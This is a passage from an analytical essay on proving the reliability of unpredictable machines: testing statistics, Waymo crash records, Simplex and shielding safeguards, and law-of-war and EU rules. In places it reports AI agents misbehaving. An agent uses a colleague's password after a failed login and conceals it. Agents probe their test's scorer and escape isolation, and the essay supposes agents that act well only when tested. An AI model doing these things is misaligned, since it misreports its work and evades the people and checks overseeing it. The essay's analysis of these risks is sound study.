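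The walking robot did not have this problem, because a missing leg is an obstacle, not a prohibition. A failed login can be either, since the server may be broken or someone may have withdrawn the agent's access. Rabanser and colleagues included authentication failures among their faults, but their fault score depends only on whether the agent completes the task. An agent that got round a failed login with somebody else's password could therefore score well for robustness, and the violation might show up only in the separate safety metrics.

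Misleading reports make this harder to detect. When an agent gives up on a task, the user knows the task is unfinished and can do it herself or grant the agent more access. If the agent instead uses a colleague's password without saying so, the user will record a success and probably give it a harder task next time.

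## Can reliability be shown without predicting individual acts?

A user who records such tasks as successes builds up a false record. If she instead checks every result properly and finds no failures, she can work out an upper limit on how often the agent fails from the number of tasks and failures alone, without predicting any of its steps. But the rarer the failures she worries about, the more tasks she has to check.

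### The rule of three

If an agent fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure. After *n* clean tasks, a tester can work out which failure rate would have made such a good run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 clean tasks.

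The 95% describes the test rather than the agent. An agent that fails at least once in 10,000 tasks on average has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good agent can easily fail the test. One that fails once in 20,000 tasks, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing all 29,956 without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 tasks to give the same assurance.

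The rule works the same way for predictable and unpredictable machines. But it requires independent tasks that are typical of real use, an agent that stays the same during the test, and a tester who notices every failure. Even to show that a drone swarm fails less than about once in 100 missions, an army would have to fly 300 realistic missions without a failure.

### Failures too rare to test for

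Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed, so testing one copy until then would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

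A requirement of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

The problem remains even when the program is predictable. Butler and Finelli point out that software is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random because the inputs it receives from outside vary. An engineer could in principle work out how the program would respond to any given input, but she cannot check every input it might receive.

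Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rate as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

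They also asked what a clean record predicts. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another *t* hours:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A tester who already had good reason to expect the program to be reliable can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from that reason rather than the test.

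Testing can show extreme reliability in systems that act rarely and run quickly in a simulator. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 1.3 years of testing could show that a program meets the aircraft standard if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot speed up its testing this way.

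### How far must a driverless car drive?

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

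In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimate that some safety comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving. Small differences are hard to establish because researchers would have to observe many deaths to detect them. For example, measuring a death rate to within 20% requires data on nearly 100 deaths, which would take almost nine billion miles to accumulate at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot show that driverless cars are safe before release through test-driving alone.

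### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its latest analysis in September (Waymo, 2026). By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures to match the districts where its cars drive most.

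| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human crash rates as exact, so they account for random variation but not for mistakes in the comparison.

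The correction for unreported crashes could be wrong. Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

Waymo's researchers have also published their methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people. Each type includes only some of the crashes, so the estimates are less certain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for one reduction in crash rate ran from 76% to 98%.

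The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 59% to 75% if the human rate is exact. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

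The two analyses are not fully independent, because IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and a careful driver would do better than average.

Still, this is strong evidence of reliability at the macro level, meaning over many trips, and nobody had to forecast when a particular car would brake or change lanes to obtain it. It does not show that unpredictable driving made the cars safer, because neither analysis measured how predictable the cars were.

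### Deaths, new cities and shared faults

At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving lead to about three deaths. RAND's calculation requires 275 million miles, so even a perfect record over 271 million would fall just short. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. In the edition covering data to March 2026, it explained that it had too few miles to judge deaths alone.

Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, so passengers and other road users faced the risk while the evidence accumulated. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release therefore still holds.

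New places raise a similar problem. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March without a serious-injury crash, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. Drivers with the human crash rate would have had a 30% chance of also having none, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. The 86% reduction in injury crashes there was statistically significant because minor injuries are more common.

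In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. But Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities in the study, people would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result substantially. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

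None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. TechSpot notes that the share of crashes that happened in the dark was higher for Waymo than for human drivers. This may be only because the taxis do more of their driving at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for that because its data on human mileage are not broken down by time of day.

The intervals also assume that crashes are independent. If a faulty update made a thousand cars misread the same temporary road sign on the same morning, they could have more crashes in an hour than in the previous year. Years of data on unrelated crashes are little help in predicting such a fault, for the same reason that adding agents with correlated errors does little to protect a group.

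### When the record stops applying

A machine's record can stop being a good guide to its reliability even if the machine hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. Suppose a car has one serious failure per million miles on dry roads and one per 10,000 miles on snow. If it builds up an excellent record in a warm city and is then used in a city where 5% of its miles are on snow, its failure rate will be almost six times as high.

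Updates change the machine itself. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. A tester who applied the rule of three strictly would restart the count after every update, so a company that updates its software every month might never finish testing.

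Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. This is a sensible way to measure its effect on road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next version, for which Waymo relies on a safety review before release. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much to trust such a process. If it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good releases, the chance is about 95%, far below what an aircraft needs. Waymo's record also depends partly on its staff, who can advise a car remotely in difficult situations.

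Random testing is less useful when an attacker can choose what the system sees. Suppose one road sign in a million has a pattern of scratches that makes a self-driving car ignore a junction. A tester who shows the car 29,956 randomly chosen signs has a 97% chance of missing it. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can scratch it into every sign in town.

Littlewood and Strigini write that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protecting a system from an enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, but protecting it from its own faults calls for a simple, conservative design. A drone swarm that improvises is highly sophisticated, which makes its own faults harder to rule out.

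A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust fully only while a test was running. An AI agent could learn to do something similar without its makers intending it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how their test's scorer worked. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, running the test for longer doesn't show how it behaves the rest of the time. People can get better evidence by checking a random sample of its real work, with no sign beforehand of which tasks they will check.

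### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can reduce how much the record has to prove. They can let a complex program choose its own acts within a boundary, and rely on something simpler to keep it inside. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this with two controllers and a switch. For a warehouse robot that must not hit a wall, it could work like this:

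1. A complex controller, perhaps a trained neural network, drives the robot. It performs well, but nobody can check everything it might do.
2. Engineers build a simple controller that only brakes. They prove from which positions and speeds it can always stop the robot in time.
3. Ten times a second, the switch assumes that the complex controller will do the worst thing it can before the next check. It then calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the robot afterwards.
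4. If so, the complex controller keeps driving. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
5. The complex controller can resume when the robot is safely clear of the wall.

When the robot is heading straight for the wall, the complex controller may keep driving as long as

*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

Here *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the robot's speed, *T* is the time between checks, *a* is the robot's maximum acceleration and *b* is its deceleration when braking. The first two terms add up to the farthest the robot can travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance after that. At 4 metres per second, with *a* and *b* both 2 metres per second squared and *T* a tenth of a second, the simple controller takes over when the robot is 4.82 metres from the wall. The engineers don't have to predict what the neural network will do when the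 robot is farther away than that.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Shielding blocks individual actions before the system carries them out. Researchers developed it mainly for programs that learn by trial and error. A shield that stops a search drone from running out of power could work as follows:

1. Engineers describe the possible situations and actions in a model, and mark the harmful situations. For the drone, these are the ones in which its battery is empty and it is away from its charging station.
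2. A computer also marks every situation in which each available action could lead to one already marked. It repeats this until it finds no more. A drone 2 kilometres from its station with enough power for 1 kilometre is still flying, but the computer marks its situation because no action can save it.
3. For each remaining situation, the computer lists the actions that cannot lead to a marked one.
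4. In flight, the shield either offers the drone's program only those actions, or checks the action it has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Suppose the drone is 6 kilometres from its station and has enough power to fly 7. It can turn back, or circle at the same distance for another kilometre. The shield stops it from flying a kilometre further out, because it would then be 7 kilometres away with power for only 6. The rescue service can therefore predict that the drone will get home without being able to predict where it will search.

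### What has to be known for the bound to hold

A shield or a reserve controller prevents particular kinds of harm, but it doesn't ensure that the system completes its task. A delivery robot that brakes at every shadow is safe but useless. People still need a record of trials to find out how often the system succeeds, but a few thousand may be enough, because an unfinished delivery is much less serious than a crash.

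The bound can then cover failures too rare to test for directly. Suppose the complex controller drives the robot to the boundary once every 1,000 hours, and the simple controller fails once in every 10,000 takeovers. The robot would crash about once in ten million hours. Engineers could check the second figure by staging 29,956 realistic takeovers, which might last a few seconds each.

This multiplication assumes that the two controllers fail for separate reasons. If a dirty camera causes one in 100 of the robot's approaches to the wall, and the switch uses the same camera, the robot will crash about once in 100,000 hours. Tests can easily miss this kind of link. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. If the failures were independent, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. Yet a team that tested the programs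 for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

The engineers' model also has to match the real world. If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well, the robot in the example can hit the wall at about 3 metres per second, even though every step of the proof is correct. Likewise, if a headwind can double the drone's power use, the drone needs enough power for 12 kilometres of still-air flight when it is 6 kilometres out, and a shield designed for still air will let it fly too far. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about proofs in general. Proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than to the product itself, so better proofs would not remove the gap between the two.

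In a swarm, the engineers also need to know what each drone's neighbours could do. One drone's shield can prevent collisions without predicting its neighbour's next turn, if it accounts for the neighbour's top speed and tightest turn. Drones can therefore improvise safely within known limits. But each drone also needs a safe fallback that still works when the others use theirs. If 200 drones all respond to danger by climbing to the same height, they may collide.

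The limits are hardest to set for AI agents that work with software and people. While engineers can list every wall in a warehouse, nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent with an email account could do harm. A shield that forbids payments above €100 will let an agent make ten payments of €90, unless engineers have set the limit on the total. The shield also fails if the agent can get round it, as the OpenAI agents got round their isolation.

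## Do law and accountability require each act to be explained?

When limits like these fail and somebody gets hurt, people want to know who is to blame and what that person has to explain. Most of the rules apply to a single attack or a single decision, and they require a sound forecast more often than an explanation. If courts instead judged a drone swarm by its record over a hundred missions, a good record would be a good defence, and if they judged every move of every drone, nobody could lawfully use a swarm that improvises.

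### The law of war applies to each attack

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties already apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. The person who launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, so she has to meet most of her duties before launching it.

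An officer has to meet the legal requirements again for each attack. Suppose a swarm has made 1,000 strikes and hit the wrong object 20 times, an error rate of 2%. It made 800 of those strikes in open country, with four errors, and 200 in towns, with 16. An officer who plans an attack in a town should expect an error rate of 8% rather than 2%. If she also knows that the swarm mistakes ambulances for army lorries, and that there are ambulances in the town, the 980 correct strikes do not excuse her.

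The law judges her by what she could reasonably have known when she attacked, so a record can support her decision if it comes from similar conditions. An accident that nobody could have foreseen does not make her guilty, but a reckless attack is unlawful even if it happens to turn out well.

Unpredictability matters most under the ban on indiscriminate attacks. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* quotes the definition from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not aimed at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or if it uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An attack using a swarm that might stray from an airfield into the next village could fall under the second or third case, no matter how often the swarm destroys the airfield.

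The same protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, infers from this in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) that designers should set weapons to avoid wrong targets even if they miss more of the right ones. A more cautious swarm would better meet the law's requirements, but it would destroy fewer enemy vehicles, so a commander who counted only destroyed vehicles would think it less reliable.

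This makes it harder to use Trusilo's distinction between the drone and the swarm. An attack is larger than one drone's turn to the left and smaller than the swarm's record. If 200 drones set out for one airfield, a lawyer could treat the mission as one attack or as many. An army cannot avoid the problem by treating the mission as one attack, because the officer would still have to consider the harm she expects from any of the drones.

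### What the Red Cross means by "unpredictable"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended in 2021 that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The test concerns effects, so a group of drones might pass it even if the officer in charge doesn't know each drone's route. It also covers use, so an army could make an acceptable weapon unacceptable by sending it somewhere nobody has tested it.

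The ICRC's position of August 2026 is similar. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. An officer must be able to do both. She may know that a drone swarm will scatter over 50 kilometres of farmland, but she has not limited its effects. If she confines the swarm to an island that holds only enemy radar stations, she has limited its effects, and she can anticipate the effects that matter even if she cannot predict which drone will hit which station.

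The surroundings can also be unpredictable. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes, so a weapon that works exactly as designed could still hit a civilian bus. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status is much less likely to change. It would also ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, partly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

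Neither restriction requires anyone to explain how the weapon works, and both would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon. They reduce the number of things an officer has to predict.

### American, NATO and British texts

US Directive 3000.09 sets the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires testing to show that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trusilo expects his swarm's improvising to help in those conditions, against an adaptive enemy. An army that wants this benefit would have to show in tests that the improvising does help and that the swarm stays within its limits.

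NATO requires AI to be "appropriately understandable" but does not specify what is appropriate. A mechanic, a pilot and a judge would need to understand different things about the same drone.

British policy is more explicit about the limits of explanation. In passages Trusilo quotes in his Lieber Institute post, the Ministry of Defence calls absolute transparency about each system's workings "neither desirable nor practicable". Understanding is still one of its five ethical principles for AI, and it wants ways to interpret systems to be part of their design throughout their lives. It also lists unpredictable behaviour, especially in new or complex environments, as a risk. The ministry asks for as much shared understanding as the context requires, which is probably the only workable standard for a large neural network. But it also buys these weapons, and a standard that depends on context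 gives it a lot of room to decide that it has explained enough.

### Four words in a UN draft

States have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a draft of these rules, which for a few weeks required the weapons to be explainable.

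| Date | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | People must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and understand its capabilities and limitations |
| July 2026 | The weapon's operation must also be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| 3 September 2026 | The first three words remained, but explainability no longer had equal standing |
| 4 September 2026 | All four words were gone, according to Human Rights Watch |

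The December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), does not contain the words "predictable" or "explainable". It would ban the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. States would control those effects by restricting the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks that the weapon may make on its own. The weapon would not be allowed to significantly change the limits of its mission without a human, for example by learning during the operation.

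Such restrictions can work without any explanation of the weapon's choices. If each strike has an independent 1% chance of hitting the wrong object, a swarm that makes 200 strikes has an 87% chance of hitting at least one wrong object. If its commander limits it to ten strikes, the chance falls to about 10%. That may still be too high near a hospital, but she can calculate it beforehand. The calculation fails if one fault misleads every drone at once.

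States disagreed about the four words at the group's final meeting, from 31 August to 4 September. Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for human control and accountability, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine, which uses many drones in its war, called the wording on predictability and reliability common sense because any responsible user would want both.

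Australia thought a weapon should be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgement. Singapore noted that several delegations were still asking how high the standard was. Without a qualifier like "adequately", a lawyer could argue that a weapon was unlawful because it had surprised its operator once.

The United Kingdom pointed out that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. It wanted the weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. It proposed dropping "traceable" because engineers use that word for reconstructing a system's data and decisions, which is close to explaining them.

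The day before the vote, Chile regretted that explainability was no longer on a par with the other three terms, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four, after Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in how people judge the result, but Austria also complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

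The final report kept the underlying idea. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, the group's Dutch chair said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch adds that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement. A state would still have to know what its swarm was likely to do to a village, but the report no longer explicitly requires the swarm's actions to be explainable.

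How much human control that means is also disputed. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, an officer could exercise all her control beforehand, by choosing the place, time and limits.

### What states agreed in November

The experts' report went to a Review Conference in Geneva, which the convention's members hold every five years. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had asked for the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 voting members. The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

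The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), its members agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an agreement instead. This mandate is weaker than the UN General Assembly had called for. According to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

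The conference therefore did not settle whether a weapon has to be predictable or explainable. Until states agree on something more specific, an officer who uses a swarm must follow the existing law of war, which does not separately require her to explain each drone's choices.

### Who needs the explanation?

Wood argues that explainability matters less on the battlefield than armed forces and campaigners think. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows a simple rule. A soldier who knows when it works can use it responsibly without being able to repair it.

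He asks who would read an explanation of a complex AI's actions. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads one during the mission. Engineers could write one beforehand, but they do not know what the weapon will encounter, from which angle or in what light. Their explanation would either leave out some possibilities or list too many to be useful.

A supervisor who can stop the weapon may have only seconds to decide, and a short explanation can mislead her. Wood borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin in which a program highlighted the parts of a photograph that supported its answer. The highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" looked much like those for "transverse flute". A fuller explanation might reveal the problem, but the supervisor would need time and technical training to follow it. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and give the weapon to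 people who know little about it.

Wood would rather have each system work with a dedicated handler, as an army dog does. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that Buddy suspects is there and for food that Buddy knows is there. He would predict Buddy's behaviour better than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist might be better at explaining dogs. A handler who has trained with a system for months could likewise learn to tell when it is about to do something foolish, without knowing why.

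Wood's example of what goes wrong without such teamwork is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook for a fighter and shot down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, and thinks an explainable system would not have prevented the disaster.

These arguments are persuasive about the moment of use but weaker as a defence of swarms. Wood recommends one handler for each system or perhaps for a small linked group, and nobody can know 200 improvising drones as he knows Buddy. An update can also change a drone's behaviour overnight, while its handler still trusts what she learned from the old version. The *Vincennes* case also supports the other side, because an interface that clearly shows what a system has detected is a simple kind of explanation. The December draft called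 for "understandable human-machine interfaces" partly for this reason.

Explanations before use can also improve a handler's predictions. Suppose engineers find that a drone recognises tanks mainly by the mud on their tracks. Unless told this, a handler who had seen the drone succeed all winter would have no reason to expect trouble in July, when there is less mud. Wood accepts that such explanations are useful, since he wants them for designers and for people who investigate faults. The disagreement is mostly about whether the findings have to reach the person who launches the weapon, and in this case they plainly should.

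### Reliable for which task and which user?

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood advises judging reliability by task and user. This applies even to a rifle, because how often it jams depends on where a soldier fires it and how well she looks after it. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism may get better results in a desert than a beginner in a laboratory.

A weapon can also hit the wrong target in a predictable way. A radar-homing missile targets the strongest signal it detects, and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. If an officer fires it near an airport and it destroys the control tower's radar, the missile has worked as designed. Wood argues that the officer is to blame, because they should have known the missile's limits.

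He also holds that a system must at least be predictable to be called reliable. But he considers army dogs reliable even though they sometimes do unexpected things, so he cannot mean that users must foresee every act. His point is more convincing if it means that users must be able to predict outcomes.

Wood describes a case in which an autonomous system clears an enemy trench without human supervision. He thinks this could be permissible if its users restrict it to a short period and a purely military position, because soldiers who shell such a trench do not judge each shell separately either. The comparison holds as long as nobody in the trench is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit the attack.

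Judging reliability by task and user works well for planning a mission, but it can be unfair for assigning blame. A manufacturer could respond to every accident by saying that the soldier was not competent enough. That response is reasonable for the radar missile, whose limits are in the manual, but much less so for a swarm that does something its makers and testers had never seen.

### Explaining a strike afterwards

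Investigators need explanations more than operators do, because they have time to read them and have to find out what happened. Under the December draft, states must have effective ways to investigate possible violations and must ensure individual accountability. Responsibility cannot pass from people to a machine. The requirement for individual accountability is in some tension with Simpson's view that responsibility falls mainly on the institutions that tested and approved a system.

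Investigators can sometimes explain how people came to launch a dangerous attack without knowing why a neural network chose the target. Suppose a drone hits a school bus. Investigators might learn from a log that the officer set the search area two kilometres too wide, and they could hold her responsible. Or they might learn that she followed her instructions, but that the testers had never included a bus in the drone's trials.

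The hard case is when everybody did their job and the drone still attacked the bus. Investigators can use logs to establish what the drone detected and when it fired, but perhaps not why. If the army cannot find the reason, it may be unable to predict whether the same thing will happen again. It ought now to foresee that it could, so it would be reckless to keep using the drone near roads as if nothing had happened.

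### Civilian decisions and foreseeable harm

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between understanding a system well enough to use it and explaining a decision to the person it affects. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives. An employer's program could meet the Article 15 standard without taking the same internal steps each time, but not if its accuracy dropped sharply from time to time.

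Article 86 comes closer to requiring an explanation of each act. When certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that harms someone, such as a job rejection, that person can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation must address that particular decision, not just the general policy, but the organisation does not have to trace every calculation in the network.

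Liability for negligence depends on foreseeable harm because people can take precautions only against dangers they have reason to expect. But they can be liable even if they could not have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. Nobody could reasonably have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable.

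By the same reasoning, a company whose delivery robot runs into a pedestrian cannot escape blame merely because nobody could predict the turn it took. Collisions with pedestrians are an obvious danger of robots on pavements. If the company knew that its robots sometimes take new routes, it had more reason to limit their speed. A victim may not have to prove negligence, since product liability law can hold even a careful manufacturer responsible for a defective product.
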